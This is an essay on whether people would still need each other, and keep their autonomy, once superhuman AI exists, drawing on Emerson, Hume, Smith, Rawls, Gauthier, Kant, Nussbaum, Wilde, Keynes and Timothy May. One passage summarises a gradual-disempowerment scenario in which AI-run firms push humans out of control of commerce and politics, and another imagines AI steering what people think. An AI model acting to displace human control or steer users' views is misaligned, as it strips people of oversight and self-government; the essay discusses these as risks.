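# Would People Still Need Each Other After Superhuman AI? Human Interdependence and Individual Autonomy

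## What it means to need other people

Human interdependence is people's reliance on one another for what they need or want, such as food and shelter, knowledge, protection and company. Philosophers and social scientists have long used it to explain why people cooperate, and some also base justice, morality or democracy on it. Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would challenge those explanations, because a person could get from a machine much of what only other people supply today. Whether people would still need each other, and whether they would be freer if they didn't, depends a good deal on what "need", "free" and "survive" mean.

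On an ordinary weekday, a secondary school chemistry teacher wakes in a flat that strangers built and drinks coffee that other strangers grew, shipped and roasted. A bus driver takes her to work. Before class a colleague explains a change in the exam rules, and for the rest of the morning thirty teenagers rely on her to explain acids. At four a doctor diagnoses a rash on her arm and writes a prescription. She argues with her brother on the phone about whether their father should still be driving. In the evening she eats with a friend she has known since she was nineteen.

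### Three kinds of interdependence

The flat, the coffee and the bus ride belong to *material interdependence*, people's reliance on each other's labour for goods, services and protection. The fire brigade belongs here too, though she didn't think about it that day. The colleague's explanation, the diagnosis and her own lessons belong to *cognitive interdependence*, reliance on others for knowledge, judgement, teaching and criticism. So does part of the quarrel with her brother, because he has noticed things about their father's eyesight that she missed. The friend at dinner is the clearest example of *personal interdependence*, reliance on particular people for love, friendship, care and recognition.

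Real encounters mix these kinds. The doctor supplies a judgement, a service and sometimes kindness. The psychologists Uriel and Edna Foa divided what people exchange more finely, into money, goods, services, information, status and love, as summarised in the online guide *Social Exchange Theories*. The first three are roughly material, information is cognitive, and love is personal. Status fits least well, though it is close to recognition from people one knows. The Foas also held that people are more satisfied when they exchange similar resources, which is one reason not to combine the kinds as "benefits". Another reason is that AI may affect them at different speeds. A program that reasons better than any doctor could take over diagnosis almost at once, but building the flat would still require bricklayers until machines could do that work too.

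Interdependence also has to be mutual, though two people seldom meet each other's needs directly. A bus driver who takes a teacher to work may have no child at the teacher's school. What she gives and what she gets are connected through wages, taxes and the work of many other people, and most interdependence in a large society is indirect in this way. Someone who still needs others after they have stopped needing her is dependent rather than interdependent, and is usually worse off.

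### Autonomy and self-sufficiency

*Autonomy* is the ability to form and follow one's own reasons and plans. *Self-sufficiency* is not needing other people. Much of the argument about AI goes wrong when writers confuse the two.

Needing other people is compatible with autonomy, and being self-sufficient doesn't guarantee it. A teacher whose doctor suggests a steroid cream needs his advice, but she makes up her own mind when she asks for his reasons, weighs the side effects against the itching and decides to wait a week. A man who grows all his own food on a remote farm, but drinks himself senseless every night despite resolving not to, needs nobody and still doesn't govern himself. With AI, someone might get everything she wants from an assistant and accept its every suggestion about what to eat, what to read and how to vote. She would have no need of other people, but she wouldn't have much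 autonomy either.

Needing other people gives them power over us. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) treats A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A, whether B depends on A for "oil resources" or "ego-support". If a man depends on someone for love and respect, that person may be able to draw him into crimes he would otherwise resist. Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes her own values so that giving in hurts less. This is a concern for autonomy because she ends up wanting what the other person demands, and an observer sees only her consent.

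So needing other people can damage self-government, but needing them less doesn't always increase it. Power in Emerson's sense is a potential, which a decent doctor or friend may never use. Reliance can also help people, as Machia explains in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships*. Partners who cooperate can achieve more than they would as individuals, though the same reliance leaves them exposed if the other turns out not to care.

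### A simple measure of dependence

Emerson's definition of dependence has two parts. A person depends on someone more, the more she cares about the goals that the other helps her reach, and less, the more easily she can reach those goals some other way. He gave only these directions and left the exact function to empirical work. For the purposes of argument a subtraction will do:

*D* = max(0, *V* − *A*)

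Here *V* is the value of the relationship to the person and *A* is her *outside option*, the best she could do without it. The comparison comes from the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, whose 1959 book founded interdependence theory.

Suppose the doctor's diagnosis is worth 100 to the teacher, and her alternative, searching online and asking her aunt, is worth 20. Her dependence on the doctor is the difference, 80. An AI whose diagnosis is worth 95 reduces it to 5. If the AI's diagnosis is worth 110, the subtraction gives −10, but need can't be negative, so her dependence is zero.

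A patient with zero dependence on her doctor may still like the doctor and keep going. Thibaut and Kelley used separate standards for satisfaction and dependence, and AURA Lab's *Social Exchange Theory* illustrates them with a graduate's first job. The graduate is satisfied if the job is better than she expected a first job to be. Whether she stays depends on what other laboratories offer, so she may leave a job she likes for a better one, or stay in a draining one because nobody else is hiring. By the same logic, people could keep enjoying each other's company, services and advice long after they stop needing them.

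Dependence also has to be measured for both parties. If the teacher's fee is worth 30 to the doctor and the next patient on his waiting list would bring him 28, he depends on her by 2. Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between the two parties' power, and the cohesion of a relationship (in a first approximation) as the average of their dependence. Before the AI arrives, the teacher depends on the doctor by 80, so his advantage is 78 and the cohesion is 41. With the AI at 95, her dependence falls to 5, his advantage to 3 and the cohesion to 3.5. The AI has removed nearly all of the doctor's power over her and nearly all of what held the two together. People who welcome such a change tend to have the lost power in mind, while those who fear it tend to be thinking of the lost tie.

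If everyone on the waiting list gets the same AI, the doctor's own alternative might drop from 28 to 5. He then depends on the teacher by 25 while she depends on him by 5, so she now has the advantage. Most adults are in the teacher's position when they buy and in the doctor's when they work, so they could lose as earners what they gain from AI as customers.

Three complications matter for everything that follows.

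- **The outside option has costs.** Emerson insisted on counting them. The AI's 95 has to be net of its price, the time it takes to check the answer and the chance that nobody will answer for a mistake. If checking the answer takes a doctor, the patient hasn't got away from doctors at all.
- **The outside option has a supplier.** Suppose one firm sells the AI worth 110 and has no rival. While doctors still practise, the teacher's dependence on the firm is only 10, because she could go back to a diagnosis worth 100. If doctors retire and nobody trains new ones, her next best option is the search engine and the aunt again, and her dependence on the firm is 90. Independence from each doctor is compatible with heavy dependence on whoever controls the replacement.
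- **Leaving destroys things.** Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga (2011), in *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*, add a term for investments, the things a person would lose if the relationship ended: time spent, confidences shared, friends in common. If twenty years of shared history with the doctor are worth 15 to the teacher, an AI at 110 still leaves her dependent by 5.

Rusbult and colleagues report a study of battered women at a shelter, in which the women's alternatives to the relationship and investments in it were strongly related to whether they went back to their partners. Their satisfaction with the relationship was weakly related or not significantly related, depending on the measure. Ties between people may therefore fade more slowly than AI improves. The study is also a reason not to treat interdependence as good in itself, since few people depend on anyone as heavily as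 these women depended on partners who abused them.

The old friend is a harder case than the doctor. Suppose the friendship is also worth 100, and that 60 of this comes from things someone else could provide, such as sound advice, jokes and company at meals. The other 40 comes from this particular friend, who was there when the teacher was nineteen and who knew her mother. If an AI companion supplies all 60, the teacher's dependence on the friend is 40, and on this view, better advice, jokes or company from the AI would not reduce it further.

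That result assumes we subtract separately for each good. If the AI's advice and jokes were worth 150 to her, a single subtraction over the whole friendship would give zero, as if enough good jokes could make up for losing the friend. Some people might accept that trade, and the measure can't show whether they would be making a mistake.

### What "survive" could mean

A claim that some part of social life will survive superhuman AI can mean that the practice continues, that it keeps its old function, or that its norms remain justified. One of these can be true without the others, as hospitality shows. Where there were no inns, a household that took in a traveller might save his life, and its own members could hope for the same help when they travelled. People still have guests, but travellers now rely mostly on hotels for shelter. Few people think they owe a passing stranger a bed, though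 most would still say that a host owes her guests decent treatment.

Different evidence bears on each sense. A survey which finds that office workers still ask colleagues for help is evidence that the practice continues, but not that they need the help, since they may just like asking. It is even weaker evidence that the practice is justified. Emerson tried to derive group norms and roles from how people even out unequal dependence, but this only explains where norms come from. A norm may deserve obedience long after the need behind it has gone, and people may also keep obeying a norm that no longer serves a purpose.

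Here, "interdependence survives" means that its function survives, so most people still need other people and have others who need them. Under this definition there are four possible outcomes, and a separate claim about scale applies across all four.

| Outcome | Do people still need each other? | Do they still govern themselves? | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | Yes | Yes | People use AI heavily and still trade, argue and raise children together on terms they choose |
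| Only interdependence survives | Yes | No | People still rely on each other's work and care, but AI systems or their owners steer what they think and plan |
| Only autonomy survives | No | Yes | Self-sufficient individuals, each with capable AI, live by their own plans |
| Neither survives | No | No | AI runs firms and states, and people live on what it or its owners provide |
| Interdependence shrinks to personal relationships | Only among friends and family | Either way | Strangers have no use for each other, but particular people still do |

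The decline that the philosopher Dan Williams forecasts in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* is compatible with any of the last three rows. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by Dean Ball published on Hyperdimensional, describes how neither interdependence nor autonomy could survive. Ball imagines a company that can do almost everything without human labour. If people only slow it down, competition pushes its owners and managers to give up control, and if this happens across the economy, humans lose their primacy in commerce and perhaps in politics. Other writers call this sort of process gradual disempowerment, since nobody has to seize power. Ball allows that people might live very well under it, so living well would not show that they were still autonomous.

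The shrinking claim follows from the measure if AI provides every replaceable good better than people do and the friend's 40 is real. It also requires everyone to have access to the AI, because a person without it still needs the bus driver and the doctor. Finally, friendships must be able to last when friends no longer need each other for anything practical, which is an assumption built into the arithmetic.

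### The premise

All five possibilities assume superhuman AI, whether people use it as a tool or it acts as an agent. In public debate, people more often use the term "superintelligence", which sets a similar bar. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The premise covers only cognitive work. Cheap robots, wide access and AI that does what its users ask are extra assumptions, and writers who seem to disagree about human nature sometimes only disagree about one of these assumptions.

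As of late November 2026, superhuman AI remained hypothetical. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes current systems as uneven, still prone to basic errors in multi-step projects and not yet able to develop a successor without people. The size of the remaining gap is disputed. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports a claim by Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, that the missing pieces are know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

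## Does justice depend on mutual need? Hume to Gauthier, 1751 to 1986

If people have reason to respect each other's property and keep their promises only because they need one another, then a technology that ended the need would also end the reason. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for tying justice to need in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He claimed that usefulness to the public is the only origin of justice and the only basis of its merit. By "justice" he meant mostly the rules of property, contract and promising. His argument deals only marginally with murder and cruelty, so his conclusion is narrower than it first sounds.

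### Hume's extreme cases

Hume changed one circumstance of human life at a time and asked whether anyone would still have a use for property. In one case, nature gives everyone whatever they could want without any work. Nobody would plough or sail, and people would spend their days on music, poetry and friendship. A man whose neighbour took his apple could reach for another just as good. Hume thought that every other social virtue would flourish there, but that "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice" would never have occurred to anyone.

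Hume also gave real examples. People leave air and water in common where both are plentiful, while in some dry countries they have owned the water and left the land unowned. So the test applies to one good at a time. Superhuman AI with cheap robots might make clothes and diagnoses as free as air, but it wouldn't create more houses on a particular beach or let everyone who wants to be a town's mayor hold the office, and people would still need rules for deciding who gets those things. Abundance is also easy to misjudge. Hume thought nobody could commit an injustice by using air lavishly, but smoke from a smelter harms the people who live downwind.

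Extreme want makes property useless too. Hume saw no crime in a shipwrecked sailor grabbing whatever will float, whoever owns it. Perfect kindness would have the same effect as plenty, because people would share without being told to. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends, and nature gives them little without work, though they can produce a great deal by working. Hume had already stressed the shortage in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, he wrote that nature seems crueller to man than to any other animal, because it gives him so many wants and so little means of meeting them.

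In another case, Hume imagined creatures living among humans who could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans would owe them "gentle usage" under what he called the laws of humanity, but not justice. Nor could the creatures own anything, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

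Nobody loses anything when justice no longer applies in the land of plenty, but when it no longer applies to the weak creatures, they lose every secure claim they might have had, while their masters lose nothing. AI could create both situations at once, with plenty for whoever controls the machines and weakness for everyone else.

This part of Hume's argument has a gap. He bases justice on its usefulness to the public, but a rule protecting the creatures' huts would be very useful to the creatures and useless only to their masters. He reaches his conclusion by excluding the creatures from the public, on the grounds that dealings with them "could not be called society", which requires some degree of equality. That is a separate premise, and the case of abundance doesn't support it. A reader can agree that property would be pointless in paradise and still think that the weak have rights.

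Hume's examples suggest that the laws of humanity may not protect the weak very well, either. He thought animals plainly had only these laws to protect them from people. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves just as far above the "Indians" and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. Women did better in his account, because although men were strong enough to keep them in something like slavery, women could usually charm men into sharing the rights of society. In Emerson's terms, the men depended on the women for something, and that dependence gave the women power.

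Hume also imagined human beings who were completely self-sufficient. If each could survive and even reproduce alone, and never dealt with anyone else, he thought these "solitary" beings would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. He expected each to put himself before all others whenever he could. The case fits people with AI only loosely, because they would still grow up in families and have friends they cared about, but it is a reason not to assume that people who don't need each other will leave each other in peace.

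Hume ended this argument with a history of how justice spreads. A family adopts rules because it needs them. When several families join, the rules extend to the whole group but "lose their force when carried one step farther". If the group later trades with other groups, the rules extend to them too. If this process can run backwards, and superhuman AI leaves people needing only their friends and relatives, Hume's theory implies that justice would shrink to that circle.

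### Smith and Durkheim on the ties between strangers

The circle is now very wide, mainly because of the division of labour. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), Hume's friend Adam Smith listed people whose work goes into a labourer's coarse woollen coat, including the shepherd, the wool-sorter, the spinner, the weaver, the sailors who bring the dyes and the people who build their ships. He concluded that even the poorest person in a civilised country needs the help of "many thousands" to maintain his way of life.

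People accept this much dependence because they gain from it. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the book's opening chapter, Smith recalled a small pin factory where ten men shared about eighteen operations and made 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought none of them could have made twenty a day working alone and untrained, so specialisation multiplied each man's output at least 240 times.

In the next chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour* (reprinted by Econlib), Smith noted that we need the help of multitudes every day, but a whole life is hardly long enough to win the friendship of a few people. Nobody could befriend everyone who helped make a coat, so we appeal to their interests. The butcher, the brewer and the baker supply dinner because doing so benefits them.

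Smith used animals to illustrate life without exchange. He thought that a grown animal in its natural state needs no other living creature, and that a mastiff's strength is no help to a greyhound. If everyone had machines that could make everything, people might have as little use for each other's talents. They might also become more alike. Smith thought that a philosopher and a street porter differ little until they are six or eight years old, and that their occupations then cause much of the difference between them.

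He also discussed the beggar, who has nothing to sell. A beggar lives on charity, but he uses the money and old clothes he gets to buy or barter for what he wants, as everyone else does. People living on a grant from the owners of AI might be in the same position. They would still choose what to buy, but the grant would depend on somebody's goodwill.

For Smith, the end of specialisation would remove the reason most strangers have to deal with each other. Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, thought much more depended on specialisation. In *Division of Labor, Book 1*, which comes from his 1893 dissertation, Durkheim (1902) distinguished two kinds of social bond. "Mechanical solidarity" joins people who are alike and share beliefs, while "organic solidarity" joins people who do different things and rely on each other, as the organs of a body do. He thought it was a law of history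 that organic solidarity grows at the expense of mechanical solidarity.

Durkheim thought that mechanical solidarity leaves little room for individuals, because the more completely a person thinks what the group thinks, the less personality she has of her own. Specialisation, in contrast, gives each person her own sphere of action while tying her more closely to society. He therefore expected autonomy and interdependence to increase together, whereas people who hope that AI will free them from each other expect autonomy to grow as interdependence declines.

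If specialisation ended, Durkheim would presumably expect one of two results. Shared belief could again hold society together, with some loss of individuality. Or nothing could replace specialisation, leaving unconnected people under an overgrown state, an arrangement he described elsewhere in the same work as a monstrosity. Of the four outcomes in the opening section, this second result is close to the loss of both interdependence and autonomy.

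His evidence for this is thin. He relied on changes in law, from rules that punish offences against shared belief to rules that settle private disputes, and anthropologists have since criticised the facts he used. Even if specialisation and individuality grew together, they wouldn't necessarily disappear together. People who no longer specialised at work could still differ in what they read, whom they loved and how they spent their time.

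### Rawls on when justice applies

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the idea of a social contract, adopted Hume's conditions and called them the "circumstances of justice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, these are the conditions under which rules of justice are possible and necessary. In these circumstances, people live near one another, have different aims, and can each gain from cooperating. Resources are moderately scarce, and nobody is so much stronger or cleverer than the rest that he can dominate them.

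Rawls used these conditions to say when questions of justice arise. To answer those questions, he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or position in it. A clever landowner can't hold out for rules that favour clever landowners, because he doesn't know that he is one. Rawls thought that people who bargained with full knowledge of their strengths would reach an agreement that gives "to each according to his threat advantage", and he wanted to avoid that.

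Suppose AI and robots do all the useful work, and some things remain scarce. Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who doesn't know whether she will own a data centre, would hardly let the owners keep everything, and she doesn't need to be useful to have a say. But Rawls described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. He assumed citizens who contribute to it over a whole life, and he put off the question of people who can't. If most people couldn't contribute, the choice made behind the veil would still be attractive, but Rawls would need to justify including them in that choice.

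### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show, without using a veil of ignorance, that purely self-interested people who know exactly what talents and possessions they have would still find it rational to be moral. His is the clearest modern version of a mutual-advantage theory, which holds that rules of justice bind people because following them benefits each party.

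Cooperation produces more than people can make separately, but each of them does best if the others keep the agreement while he cheats. Gauthier's solution was for people to develop a settled disposition to keep agreements with others who have the same disposition. They also have to settle the terms, and for this he proposed a rule called minimax relative concession. Each party begins from a baseline, which is roughly their outside option. Each then claims as much of the cooperative surplus as they could possibly have, as the blog post *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010) explains, and they settle on the terms that make the largest relative concession as small as possible. For each party,

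relative concession = (claim − share) ÷ (claim − baseline)

The chemistry teacher from the earlier example could run an online revision course with a programmer. Working separately, she earns 20 a week from private lessons and he earns 40. The course would bring in 100, so the surplus is 40. Neither can get any of the surplus without the other, and each opens by claiming all of it, so she asks for 60 and he asks for 80. Their claims add up to 140, which is 40 more than the course would bring in.

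| Teacher's share | Programmer's share | Her relative concession | His relative concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under the rule, she gets 40 and he gets 60. An equal split of the income would require him to give up three quarters of what he could have gained and her only a quarter, though it might look fairer. They divide the surplus equally here because both could have gained the same amount. If she could have gained at most 10 and he could have gained 40, and they could trade one gain for the other at a steady rate, she would get 5 and he would get 20.

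Gauthier later changed his mind about part of this. In 2013, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he stopped treating the problem as a bargain and asked instead which outcome gives the worst-off party the largest share of their potential gain. The teacher gains 20 out of a possible 40, and so does the programmer, so the answer is again 40 and 60. (A party's proportionate gain is just 1 minus their relative concession.)

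The teacher's contribution falls to zero if an AI that costs the programmer almost nothing can write the lessons and answer the pupils' questions as well as she does. He can then earn the whole 100 without her. If her private pupils stay, she still earns 20. Their earnings total 120 whether or not they cooperate, so the surplus is zero and her claim equals her baseline. Her relative concession is zero divided by zero, so there is no bargain to which the rule could apply. If her pupils leave for the course, which seems likely, her baseline also falls to zero.

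She hasn't become lazier or less honest, and she may need the money more than she did, but none of that gives her a claim in this bargain. The programmer will soon have no claim either if the AI's owner can run the course without him.

Owning something useful would help the teacher, because Gauthier's parties bargain with their possessions as well as their skills. Suppose she has lost her pupils but owns a studio that would raise the course's income from 100 to 110. The surplus is then 10, and she gets 5 of it. So only people with land or shares in AI companies could keep their claims after their labour had lost its value.

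Gauthier's restriction on the baseline, which he adapted from John Locke, forbids anyone to improve his own position by worsening someone else's. It would stop the programmer from taking the teacher's flat, but it might not protect her from losing her pupils, because Gauthier thought a perfectly competitive market needs no moral constraints. The more serious problem is his reason for wanting a fair baseline, which was that people won't reliably keep an agreement if others forced them into their starting position. If the programmer doesn't want an agreement with the teacher, he doesn't need her to keep one, so this argument gives him no reason to respect her baseline when she most needs that protection.

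Critics have long raised a version of this problem about people with severe disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Lawrence Becker's 2005 reply that self-interested people would buy into a social insurance scheme covering anyone who couldn't contribute. But people who know they are healthy won't want to pay the same premiums as people who know they are not.

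That difficulty may be smaller for AI, at least for now. Most workers don't know whether a machine will replace them in three years or in thirty, so many of them have a selfish reason to agree today that the gains will be shared. But the owners would have to pay later, when the workers they owe can no longer offer them anything or do them any damage. They would have to keep their promise simply because they had become the sort of people who keep promises. Gauthier thought rational people would become like that, but many commentators doubt it, even for partners who will meet again and can still be useful to each other.

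Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis offered another reply. They argued that dependent people contribute by trusting those who look after them, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. This argument works best where human carers need that trust, whereas a robot may be able to deliver dinner without it.

### Kant, Barry and Nussbaum

Immanuel Kant rejected the whole approach. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace something that has a price, but what has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant said that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price" because we enjoy them. Human beings, he argued, have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law. On this view, an AI might drive the price of the teacher's chemistry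 lessons and jokes to zero without changing what other people owe her.

Kant's view conflicts directly with Hume's. Hume's weak creatures could reason, and for Kant that is enough to give them full claims against their masters, even if they could never resist.

But one of Kant's arguments for helping others depends, awkwardly, on need. He imagines a prosperous man who won't rob people who are struggling but won't help them either, because he considers their troubles no concern of his. Kant admitted that the human race could survive if everyone behaved like this, but objected that the man couldn't consistently want such a world, because he might someday need other people's love and sympathy himself. A man with a superhuman assistant could reply that he expects no such time. Kant's other argument, that we must treat humanity in every person as an end in itself, doesn't depend on what the helper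 might need, so it gives Kantians a better basis for a duty to help that would outlast interdependence.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the British political philosopher Brian Barry gave the two views their usual names, justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. On the first view, fair terms serve each party's interests given their power, and people follow them out of self-interest. On the second, fair terms are those that everyone could accept without using a bargaining advantage, and people follow them because they want to act in ways they can justify to others. Barry thought that both Hume and Rawls mixed the two.

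In the case of the revision course, Gauthier asks what the teacher can add, while Barry would ask whether she could reasonably reject a rule under which the programmer keeps everything and she gets nothing. She obviously could if that rule is part of a system that leaves her destitute in a very rich society. She might have a weaker complaint if she had a decent income from another source, so impartiality doesn't entitle her to half of this particular course.

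A follower of Gauthier will say that Barry has assumed what he needed to prove, since a person who doesn't care about justifying himself has no reason to take part. That is true, but Gauthier's answer to that person has a drawback. On his theory, if the programmer cheats a useful partner, he can accuse himself of nothing worse than irrationality. Most people think he has wronged her, and would have wronged her just as much if she had been useless to him.

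The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to contract theory on behalf of people with disabilities. Silvers and Stein, in *Disability and the Social Contract*, summarise her as arguing that the traditional theory excludes them, along with animals and economically underdeveloped nations. Nussbaum (2006), in *Frontiers of Justice*, treated all three as problems that current theories had neglected. She had already discussed disability in lectures in 2002 and 2003. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, argued that expected profit can't be the reason a society includes people with severe mental disabilities. She thought this was a problem even for Rawls, since his theory still depends on rough equality between people who expect to gain from cooperation.

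Nussbaum replaced the bargain with the idea that people are held together "by the love of justice as well as the need for justice", and by affection and compassion. She also rejected Kant's idea that dignity belongs to reason alone. Humans are needy animals who start as babies and often end up dependent again, and she thought that their need is part of their dignity and gives them a claim to support. Her theory keeps need but doesn't require it to be mutual, so a child who will never do anything useful for her neighbours can still have a claim on them.

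Nussbaum's view suits a world in which AI has made most people useless to the economy better than Kant's or Gauthier's does. Its implications are less clear if AI also meets everyone's needs. A claim to be fed matters little to someone whose machines feed her, but she might still have a claim to be included, because Nussbaum counts living with others and taking part in political choices among the abilities a just society must secure. Much would then depend on whether an AI companion could satisfy the need for other people or only make it less noticeable.

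### Whether justice would survive, or only ought to

Kant and Barry address only whether norms remain justified, which is one of the three senses of "survive" in the opening section. If either is right, the teacher keeps her claims when nobody needs her, and Hume was wrong to think that obligation ends with usefulness. But neither shows that anyone would honour those claims, and there could be many people like Kant's prosperous man.

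Nussbaum takes changes in how the law treats children with disabilities as evidence that people pursue justice for its own sake. She recounts that in 1892 the highest court of Massachusetts let the Cambridge schools exclude a boy with a mental disability because his looks and behaviour disturbed the other pupils. In 1972 a federal court ruled that the District of Columbia couldn't use lack of money as a reason to deny such children a suitable free education, and in 1975 Congress turned the ruling into federal law. A strict mutual-advantage theory has trouble explaining these changes, because children with severe disabilities hadn't become much more productive in the meantime.

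They happened, though, in a society where nearly everyone still needed nearly everyone else. The children had parents who worked, voted and hired lawyers. The children were also a small minority, so including them was affordable, and schooling made some of them more able to earn a living, a benefit Becker could count. The history shows that people who depend on each other will sometimes extend justice to others who can't give anything back. It is much weaker evidence about a society where most people can't give anything back and a few owners don't depend on them.

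Hume admitted that people are so used to blaming injustice that they often do it without thinking of the consequences, and that they carry on "mechanically" with what they first did for a reason. So the practice of justice could outlast the need for it, perhaps by generations. But he was describing a habit that necessity renews every day in every society, and he had no example of one that continued after the necessity had gone. His example of the Europeans suggests that the habit would not last, since they dropped it as soon as they thought they could do so without harm to themselves.

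The case that justice *should* survive the end of mutual need therefore seems strong, unless one already accepts Hume's or Gauthier's premises, but the case that it *would* survive is weak.

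## Technology as release from dependence: Oscar Wilde to the accelerationists, 1891 to 2026

Hume thought that people deal justly with each other because they need each other. Other writers have seen this need mainly as a nuisance or a form of servitude, and have hoped that machines would end it. They disagree about who should own the machines, and by the 1990s at least one no longer expected people to survive long enough to benefit.

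### Wilde and Keynes on life without toil

In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), the Irish writer Oscar Wilde argued that the chief advantage of socialism would be relief from the "sordid necessity of living for others". In his view, this necessity made the poor do work they hated for whoever would pay them, and led better-off people to waste their lives on charity that only prolonged poverty.

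Wilde wanted machines to free people from work such as mining coal, cleaning the streets and running messages on wet days. He agreed with the Greeks that culture requires slaves, but proposed using machines instead of people. A voluntary association, which he still called the State, would make useful things, and individuals would make beautiful ones.

As evidence, Wilde cited Byron, Shelley, Browning and Victor Hugo, who could develop their own personalities because they had private means and never worked for hire. He wanted everyone to have that advantage. But he chose these men because they wrote great poetry, and many people with private incomes never wrote any.

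Wilde expected free individuals to go on loving each other, but he wanted their affection to carry no obligations. He admired Jesus for refusing to let a follower go and bury his father. The chemistry teacher and her brother face this kind of obligation when they argue about whether their father should still be driving. A self-driving car would end that argument, but they would still argue about who should visit him on Sundays.

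Wilde was more careful about autonomy than many later enthusiasts. He thought that harsh authority at least provokes rebellion, while kind authority leaves people comfortable, "like petted animals", and unaware that they are thinking other people's thoughts. The person in the opening section who accepts her assistant's every suggestion would be in much the same position.

Wilde also saw that when one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, he keeps what it makes and the five hundred go hungry. He therefore wanted everyone to own the machines in common. He warned that governments with economic as well as political power would become "Industrial Tyrannies", yet the State he proposed would make every necessity. He insisted that all association would be voluntary, but people who could get bread only from the State would still depend on it.

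The English economist John Maynard Keynes drew the opposite lesson from people with private incomes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he called the wealthy an advance guard spying out the promised land for everyone else, and thought most of them had failed disastrously. He meant those with an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties", so he seems to have thought their lack of ties was part of the problem.

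Keynes had much better evidence than Wilde that abundance was coming. He estimated that living standards in the civilised parts of the world had at most doubled between 2000 BC and 1700, and had since risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States. American factories produced 40 per cent more per head in 1925 than in 1919. He predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. They might then work fifteen hours a week, mostly because they would need some work to be content.

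John Maynard Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above our neighbours. Machines could satisfy the absolute needs, but the relative ones might have no limit. A person with relative needs can't do without other people, if only because she wants to be ahead of them.

Keynes also expected abundance to change people's duties to their neighbours. He thought it would still make sense to work for the good of others after it had stopped making sense to work for one's own. Hume thought justice would be useless in a land of plenty, but Keynes still saw a use for generosity, at least until everyone had enough.

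Growth in rich countries has so far stayed within the range Keynes predicted, but the fifteen-hour week never came. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about work "far off the mark". *Labor's Paradise Lost*, also in Project Syndicate, points to distribution, noting that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Keynes had supposed that people would be eight times better off "on the average". Because an average can rise eightfold while most people gain very little, his growth figures were poor evidence about how people would live, though good evidence about wealth.

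### Cryptography as a way out

Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, was more interested in escaping supervision than toil. May (1988) wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* for like-minded technologists and gave it out at a cryptography conference. He predicted that people would soon do business and sign contracts without ever learning each other's legal names.

In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May (1994) described how encryption could let people communicate and trade anonymously. A sender encrypts a message in several layers, one for each of a chain of relay computers called remailers. Each remailer removes a layer, finds the next address and passes the message on, so no single remailer knows both who wrote it and who will read it. A digital pseudonym lets someone build a reputation under a name that nobody else can forge or trace, and digital cash lets her get paid.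 Governments can't easily tax or forbid sales they don't see.

People would then be free from coercion by governments and by their physical neighbours, who couldn't identify them online, though in *Cyphernomicon* May claimed only that people could opt out of government "at least partly". They would still need someone to trade with. May remarked that "one can, after all, only read the books which someone has written". He expected people to belong to "virtual communities", in which he included the Catholic Church, the Boy Scouts and the Mafia. In the subtraction from the opening section, cryptography raises a person's outside option by adding partners in other countries, so she depends less on the people who live near her. People still depend on each other, but they have more choice about whom they depend on.

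As evidence, he could cite about twenty remailers of the layered kind and tens of thousands of people who had used anonymous remailing. He also considered a simpler Finnish service a success, although it used no encryption. Its users could hide their identities from their neighbours, but they depended on the honesty of its operator, Johan Helsingius, and on his distance from most countries' courts. In 1995 the Finnish police made Helsingius identify one of his users, and he closed the service the next year.

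May admitted that anonymous markets would also let people buy assassinations and extortion. Anyone afraid of an anonymous extortionist has a new reason to need other people.

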